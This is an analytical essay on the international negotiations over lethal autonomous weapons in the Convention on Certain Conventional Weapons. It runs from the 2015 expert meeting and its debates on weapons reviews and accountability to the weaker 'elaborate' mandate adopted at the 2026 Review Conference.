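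The claim that reviews catch unlawful weapons met more resistance. India, worried about creeping technology, asked when an upgraded weapon becomes a new one that requires a review. Reviewers could agree to look again whenever an update changes what a weapon may attack, but each government would still choose its own threshold. Human Rights Watch (2014) had suggested that reviews could complement a ban by identifying when a technology was becoming a prohibited weapon, though states would first have to define what was prohibited.

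Brazil asked whether countries would develop different benchmarks, perhaps even within the same army. Reviews already differed, as some states considered human rights law or likely changes in the law and others did not. The organisation Article 36 added that compliance was low and transparency lacking. It later reported a lack of evidence that reviews had ever stopped the adoption of a problematic weapon. This proves little, because a government that rejects a weapon in secret leaves no public evidence, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from confirming that reviews work.

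Even if every state reviewed its weapons carefully, it would not follow that existing law is enough. China asked why states had established the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 already existed. Both treaties came after the 1977 protocol, and the organisation Article 36 says that states created the CCW partly because the protocol's provisions on weapons were so broad. Under the third American test, reviewers can reject a weapon for belonging to a prohibited class only if states have already prohibited that class, so reviews can help enforce bans but can hardly replace them.

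On the panel, Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC encouraged all states to conduct reviews but said LAWS raised too many issues to leave to national reviews alone. She said governments might apply IHL inconsistently, which could make it necessary to prohibit a specific weapon. The ICRC told the final session that better national reviews were "not a substitute" for considering limits on autonomy at the international level.

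The panel also heard a recommendation that states take a "legal pause", holding off on new law while development continued. The organisation Article 36 doubted that this would really be a pause. In its experience, governments that wanted to keep a harmful weapon often argued that it was lawful because nobody had prohibited it. A pause in lawmaking would give them time to acquire weapons that they could then defend with the same argument.

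### If a weapon could obey the law

In its *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva asked what legal basis there would be for banning an autonomous weapon that complied fully with IHL and was more precise than one under human control. It answered that an ethical objection remained, which Greece shared. The only legal principle it could find to express that objection was the Martens Clause, under which people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Greece doubted that such a general principle could support new binding rules. From a purely legal angle, it agreed with Boothby that thorough reviews were the only practical solution for the time being.

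Human Rights Watch gave the clause more weight and saw "considerable evidence" that people regarded fully autonomous weapons as contrary to public conscience. After the 2014 meeting, the organisation Article 36 had pointed to a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed them. That is a modest majority in one country, and few respondents could have seen such weapons. Russia called the clause an integral part of customary law and a significant barrier in the debate on LAWS, but did not support a ban.

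The U.S. delegation replied that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". In its view, the clause recognises that customary principles still govern conduct when no specific rule applies, and a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it. The delegation accepted that humanity and public conscience were relevant to the moral debate and might indicate emerging norms, but it warned against confusing what is "legally prohibited" with what is "morally undesirable".

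Greece's example is a good answer to anyone who says that LAWS are already illegal, but it does not show that states lack grounds for banning them. A treaty binds states because they consent to it, and they may consent for ethical or strategic reasons as well as legal ones. Ireland had said on the Monday that the CCW exists to regulate or ban weapons whose effects "trouble the conscience of humanity". States could therefore still legally ban the weapon Greece imagined, though they would lack one of the main reasons for doing so.

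### The precedents

Campaigners' favourite example was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Greece thought the comparison failed because those lasers broke the existing rule against superfluous injury, which a future autonomous weapon might not break. Human Rights Watch had told the 2014 meeting that states adopted the protocol largely out of concern about the Martens Clause. Both could have played a part. But if Greece was right, the example is also a problem for Boothby and Jensen, because states wrote an explicit ban even though a general rule arguably covered the weapon.

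Jensen cited earlier proposals to ban submarines and the use of balloons as weapons platforms, which states had abandoned. Goose dismissed this "history lesson" in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015). He pointed instead to the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. He said military lawyers had called both bans unnecessary and unachievable, and he named Boothby among the opponents of the cluster munitions ban. Goose expected a ban on fully autonomous weapons "in a matter of a few years".

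By late 2026 states had adopted no treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Many governments gave up weapons they already owned under the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. States also negotiated both treaties outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any single government can block an agreement. Autonomy is harder to isolate than a laser built to blind, because engineers can add it to many kinds of weapon. Military planners also value it, partly because it lets weapons work without constant communication. Navies valued submarines too, and proposals to ban them after the First World War failed.

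Bonnie Docherty offered an older precedent in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018). A 1907 Hague Convention prohibited unanchored sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The example is useful because the drafters objected to the loss of control itself. But the convention still allowed anchored mines that became harmless if they broke loose, so the drafters accepted a weapon that nobody controlled as long as it stayed in one place.

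### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

Reviews take place before a weapon enters service and do not determine who is to blame if it later kills civilians unlawfully. Goose complained that nobody on Wednesday's panel had addressed that question. Human Rights Watch had just published a report concluding that it would be "virtually impossible" in most situations to hold a person accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Human Rights Watch (2015) told the meeting that without accountability there would be no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims.

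France and Germany saw a possible legal vacuum over who could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The candidates included the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander who ordered the mission and the operator who oversaw it. Criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. A commander who sends out an approved weapon for its approved purpose may have none of these, and a programmer may have finished work years earlier. France concluded that international humanitarian law needs the backing of criminal law to be effective.

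Ireland and Sweden considered it beyond dispute that states are responsible for the weapons they use, however many people or machines share in a decision. The British and American delegations described their targeting procedures and said that a person was accountable at every step. State responsibility is separate from individual accountability. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime, so victims could still get redress. But compensation does not punish anyone, and it depends on knowing which state was responsible. Greece asked whether an attack by autonomous weapons might be hard to trace.

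Some individual liability would remain. A commander who released a weapon over a crowded town, knowing that it could not tell soldiers from civilians, would be as culpable as one who shelled the town. It is harder to hold anyone liable when everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still attacked the wrong people. Accidents with ordinary weapons raise the same problem, but such accidents would probably become more common if weapons selected more of their own targets. A favourable review might even make prosecution harder, because the commander could cite it as a reason for trusting the weapon.

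### What reviewers do not assess

Reviewers examine one state's use of one weapon and do not normally consider how rival states will respond. Two countries could each approve a lawful weapon and still create a dangerous situation if the weapons reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. ICRAC raised this possibility on the Wednesday and complained that the legal discussion had ignored the law on when states may go to war, which is separate from the law on how they may fight.

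Several governments had fears of this kind. China thought LAWS could upset the strategic balance and make victims of developing countries that did not have them. Pakistan expected them to encourage war, and Iraq and Sierra Leone worried that terrorists would obtain them. India asked how a state that relied on such weapons would know when it had achieved its political objective and should stop fighting. Boulanin thought China, India and Russia had another motive, since they valued autonomy themselves but feared an arms race that would widen the American lead. The United Kingdom also asked whether LAWS might encourage arms races, even though it thought existing law was sufficient.

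The speakers had little evidence in 2015 and did not prove that the weapons would be destabilising. But even if a weapon passes a legal review, the review cannot answer that objection. A government that wants to prevent an arms race needs some assurance about what other governments are doing, and a secret national procedure does not provide it.

### Transparency and its opponents

Germany wanted to begin by making weapons reviews more transparent. It suggested that the CCW provide a framework for states to publish how they conduct reviews, and it offered to support a "transparency instrument". Sweden favoured sharing information and was willing to work on national focal points. That idea came from SIPRI's Ian Anthony, who thought governments should collect information systematically and meet more than once a year. The United States proposed that states agree in November 2015 on a document,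 such as a set of best practices or a political declaration, describing a sound review process for all weapons. The delegation said the document would not endorse LAWS and would be an interim step that did not replace further talks. The Netherlands went further and wanted states to examine one another's reviews.

These proposals would have helped governments that had no procedures to copy. But they mostly concerned how states conduct reviews, with little about what reviewers had decided. A state could disclose its review staff and testing facilities without revealing whether it had approved an autonomous weapon that targets people. The ICRC more usefully asked states to share their experience of reviewing existing weapons with autonomous functions, to help in setting international limits. Human Rights Watch (2015) likewise wanted states to explain how they kept control over such weapons.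 Sarah Knuckey of Columbia Law School, who opened the session on transparency, thought that openness would allow discussions based on evidence but could not resolve the ethical and legal questions.

Russia thought transparency was premature without a definition. It also doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, given their commercial interests and the competitive advantage at stake. India agreed that transparency was premature and asked why the CCW was discussing LAWS at all if national reviewers were to deal with them. It did not oppose discussing reviews, but warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise the production of these weapons. Pakistan also feared legitimising LAWS and said the meeting did not need to discuss reviews, which it called a "purely national exercise".

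Russia's doubt about candour was realistic and is a reason not to expect much from transparency, but it does not explain why states should not try it. The objection from India and Pakistan is more serious, because a set of best practices for reviewing LAWS implies that some LAWS will pass. The American promise that the document would not endorse the weapons only partly solves this problem, since governments that had agreed on how to approve a weapon would find it harder to say later that nobody should have it. Ghana offered a way around the problem by supporting work on reviews as part of a drive towards a treaty.

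The organisation Article 36 wanted the CCW to discuss how states review weapons of every kind separately from LAWS, which it wanted to address through international rules. The next informal meeting, in April 2016, kept the two subjects together by including weapons reviews in the session on IHL, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). Reaching Critical Will noted that Biontino, in his report on that meeting, wrote that some states thought existing reviews were inadequate for assessing LAWS.

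## From the 2015 meeting to the Group of Governmental Experts

Before states could act on autonomous weapons, they had to agree on a body to do the work. On Friday 17 April 2015, the last day of the meeting, they debated whether to hold more informal meetings or set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

### What a formal group would change

The chair of an informal meeting writes its report in a personal capacity, whereas a GGE works to a mandate and governments adopt its report by consensus.

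Some of the practical advantages that campaigners claimed for a GGE were small. Wareham wrote that a GGE would be open to NGOs and to states outside the treaty, and that the UN would translate the key documents. But states outside the treaty and 50 campaigners had already attended the informal meeting, and Biontino's programme and food-for-thought paper had appeared in all the official UN languages.

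The larger difference was authority. Austria said a GGE "provides a more authoritative basis for the work", and a government can less easily disown a report it has approved than one a chair wrote alone. There was also precedent for using a GGE, as CCW states had used such groups over two decades to discuss landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. The work on explosive remnants led to a protocol, but the work on cluster munitions did not.

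The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hoped to repeat the success. It wanted a GGE to do preparatory work in 2016 so that the Review Conference that December, the treaty's main conference, normally held every five years, could open negotiations on a sixth protocol. Human Rights Watch asked for three to four weeks of meetings in 2016 instead of the usual one. A government that opposed new law therefore had reason to be wary of a GGE, even if its first mandate was limited to discussion.

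But a GGE also gave such a government more power over the text. A chair writing in a personal capacity can record that most speakers wanted a rule and a few did not, while a GGE needs those few to agree before it can include that sentence.

### The last day's debate

Twenty-eight states spoke about the way ahead, and none opposed further talks. Goose (2015) said that day, in *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, that there was clearly a consensus to continue the following year, but not yet on what form the work should take.

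Wareham reports that at least a dozen states explicitly supported a GGE, but her summaries of the speeches include only ten, or eleven if Cuba is counted, which asked for formal discussions without naming a GGE. The table sorts all 28 speakers according to those summaries.

| Position on 17 April 2015 | States |
|---|---|
| Supported a GGE | Austria, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Netherlands, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, Switzerland |
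| Wanted formal discussions | Cuba |
| Flexible | Turkey, United States |
| Preferred to renew the mandate or meet informally again | France, India, United Kingdom |
| No recorded preference | Algeria, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Colombia, Ghana, Mexico, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Zambia |

The American delegation pointed out that this was only the ninth day the CCW had spent on the subject. It saw "many unanswered questions" and wanted more meetings in 2016, but would accept either format. France wanted to renew the mandate as it stood, and the United Kingdom supported another informal meeting.

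India was "cautious" about a GGE and preferred to keep the existing mandate and organise the meetings differently. It thought the talks might have reached a point where the key question was "not input from outside, but common ground inside", meaning that delegations had heard enough from invited experts and needed time to reach agreement among themselves. That reasoning almost supported a GGE, since a GGE exists for that purpose.

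China called the work "initial" and wanted chairs and experts to come from a fairer spread of regions. It did not say whether it wanted a GGE, though the Campaign cited China's wish for broader participation as an argument for a GGE. Sierra Leone wanted a GGE and asked that the next meeting concentrate on results rather than go over the same issues.

Of the ten states that explicitly backed a GGE, only Pakistan also called for a ban during the week. The other states that called for a ban were Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Ghana, the Holy See and Palestine. Croatia and Ireland, also among the ten, wanted to keep a prohibition under consideration. Germany and the Netherlands supported a GGE, as the Campaign wanted, but not the treaty it sought. Germany wanted the group to "discuss and propose transparency measures", and the Netherlands wanted it to cover human control, command and control, and peer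 review of weapons reviews.

Resistance to a GGE did not come mainly from governments that wanted the weapons. According to Wareham, only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons, and the United States was flexible about the format of the talks. France and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire such weapons, but preferred to avoid a more formal process.

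### The chair's report

Late on Friday the eight friends of the chair summed up their sessions, and Biontino presented a draft report, parts of which he had already delivered during the week. Wareham gives its length as both 27 and 28 pages. India, Cuba, the United States and others commented on the draft, but the meeting did not adopt it because it was Biontino's own report, not a formal outcome. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW 2015 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons* lists the draft and the final version as separate documents.

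Germany's national statement that day contained the best-known list of "common ground", which is easy to confuse with Biontino's report because he was also German. The list included the points that LAWS did not exist and that no state seemed to be developing them. Switzerland welcomed a common understanding that existing law "fully applies", although China had questioned this. The ICRC saw broad agreement that people must keep control over the critical functions of weapons, and Ireland noted that almost every delegation that had spoken rejected removing human control from life-and-death decisions. Human control had the widest support, but only because delegations did not have to define it.

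Biontino and the Campaign also disagreed about how much interest there was in transparency. Opening the final debate, Biontino spoke of "widespread" calls to focus on it and said that "many" were interested in weapons reviews. Wareham attributed both ideas to a "handful" of states. Her own summaries support neither description. At least eight of the 28 speakers in that debate favoured more work on transparency or reviews, but in the session on transparency just before it, six of the ten states that spoke thought the subject premature or wanted to settle other questions first. Both accounts came from interested parties. Germany was promoting a transparency instrument, and the Campaign feared that such an instrument would be adopted instead of a treaty.

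### A third informal meeting

Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who was to chair the annual meeting of states parties on 12 and 13 November 2015, led the consultations on what to do next. At that meeting, Human Rights Watch (2015) said the two rounds of talks had "helped establish a common base of knowledge". Views still diverged widely, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, and the states parties agreed only to a third informal meeting, again under Biontino.

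The new mandate, as quoted by the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015), was to "discuss further" the same questions as before, but with two changes. Biontino would report to the Review Conference in December 2016, which had the power to set up a GGE. The mandate published by UNODA also allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus, whereas the 2015 meeting had not been able to agree on anything.

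This result closely matches the positions states took on 17 April. France, India and the United Kingdom got another informal meeting. Pakistan, which had wanted a GGE that would report to the Review Conference, did not get the group but did get a report to the conference. The decision can't be credited to Biontino's report, but the April debate did show which next step no state would block. Under the consensus rule, that was probably more useful than persuading a majority.

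### The decision to create the GGE

The third meeting took place from 11 to 15 April 2016. Acheson (2016), in *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 2*, found that most speakers on the first day again insisted on human responsibility for the use of force. Some wanted a multilateral instrument to prevent LAWS, and a handful repeated their objections to one. The United States' *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) said there were still "divergent views in the CCW on what weapon systems we are trying to discuss". The meeting nevertheless used its new power to agree on recommendations.

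The Fifth Review Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. Its first decision established an "open-ended" GGE, open to any state, to meet for ten days in 2017. The group was to follow the agreed recommendations and report to that year's meeting of states parties, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, one of the firmest supporters of a ban, presided over the conference. The GGE's first chair was Amandeep Singh Gill of India, whose government had been cautious 20 months earlier about creating such a group.

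The same document contains the clearest official link to the 2015 meeting. In it, the conference "welcomes" the informal discussions of 2014, 2015 and 2016 and "takes note" of the chairs' reports, which means it acknowledges them without endorsing their contents. The GGE was based directly on the April 2016 recommendations. The 2015 meeting contributed mainly by keeping the talks going and bringing more governments into them. Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Poland, Sri Lanka and Zambia first stated their views on the subject during that meeting.

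### From first session to guiding principles

The conference had planned a first session for April 2017 if the money arrived by 1 March, and for August if it did not. The GGE did not meet until November.

Some of the papers for that session, listed by Reaching Critical Will, continue arguments from 2015. Belgium submitted "Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper on weapons review mechanisms. Both had raised the subject on the last day of the April 2015 meeting, when the Netherlands asked for peer review of weapons reviews and Switzerland asked for best practices. France and Germany, which had disagreed over whether to create a GGE, submitted a joint paper to it.

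In 2019 the states parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up. The principles affirm, among other things, that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that states should review new weapons. Most of the principles' subjects had come up in April 2015. For example, the principles warn against describing these technologies as if they were human, and Karolina Zawieska, an invited speaker in 2015, had devoted her talk to the difference between "human" and "human-like". This overlap does not prove that her talk led to the principle.

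Consensus also limited how specific the principles could be. Every government could accept that people remain responsible, because the principle does not specify what a commander must know or be able to do before an attack.

### The mandate of 2023

In November 2023 the states parties gave the GGE up to three more years to work out the elements of an instrument. They still referred to the 2016 decision and its recommendations, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) cites as the basis for the group's work. The GGE remained open to states outside the CCW, international organisations and NGOs, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

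The group finished that work with the report of 4 September 2026, which also contains the characterisation of LAWS. Its measures for complying with IHL include suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration and geographical area of an operation, as well as the ability to stop a weapon where feasible. These details appear in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that also draws on the final document of the conference that followed. The limits closely resemble those the organisation Article 36 proposed in 2015 for keeping control over an attack. Other governments and organisations had repeated the idea many times by 2026, so only part of the credit belongs to the 2015 meeting.

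The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of IHL and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text. Biontino could have recorded this support in his own report, but a formal group like the GGE had to leave it out if even one government refused.

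### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. It had to decide what the GGE would do next, and the main proposals differed widely. The table, based on 日本時事新聞's account, compares them with the mandate that states adopted.

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
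| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal nature is left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also said nobody had shown that LAWS needed new legal restrictions. The seven states replied, in effect, that ten years of discussion was enough and that negotiators could deal with the remaining disagreements.

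Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW states to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Unlike the General Assembly, however, the CCW cannot decide by majority. The states parties could not even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, both of which the 2016 conference had adopted on its first day.

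### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the final hours is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and his account of the closed-door talks is partly second-hand.

According to Løvold, most states at first supported the proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, but it no longer provided for a treaty.

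Russia reportedly objected to both. Delegates said the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, confirmed part of this. He said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. He did not name them, and the final document does not identify any objectors either, according to 日本時事新聞. The claim that Russia blocked the word is therefore plausible but rests largely on Løvold. Washington opposed a binding result in its own working paper, but that does not show that it objected to this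 word.

Negotiating usually means bargaining over terms that governments expect to accept, which implies that they have already agreed there should be a deal. A group can elaborate a text without that agreement, though its work may still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. Unlike that committee, the GGE has no instruction to produce a convention or protocol, and this weakens its 2026 mandate more than the word "elaborate" does.

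Under the mandate, the GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. It will consider how existing IHL applies to LAWS, what measures would help states to comply, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Its report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Thoni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. The mandate allows this but does not require the group to agree on any prohibition.

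The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not produced a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Still, the GGE has moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, which is further than any earlier mandate went. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the states parties in 2028. It can recommend a protocol only if every participating government accepts the recommendation, and the protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.
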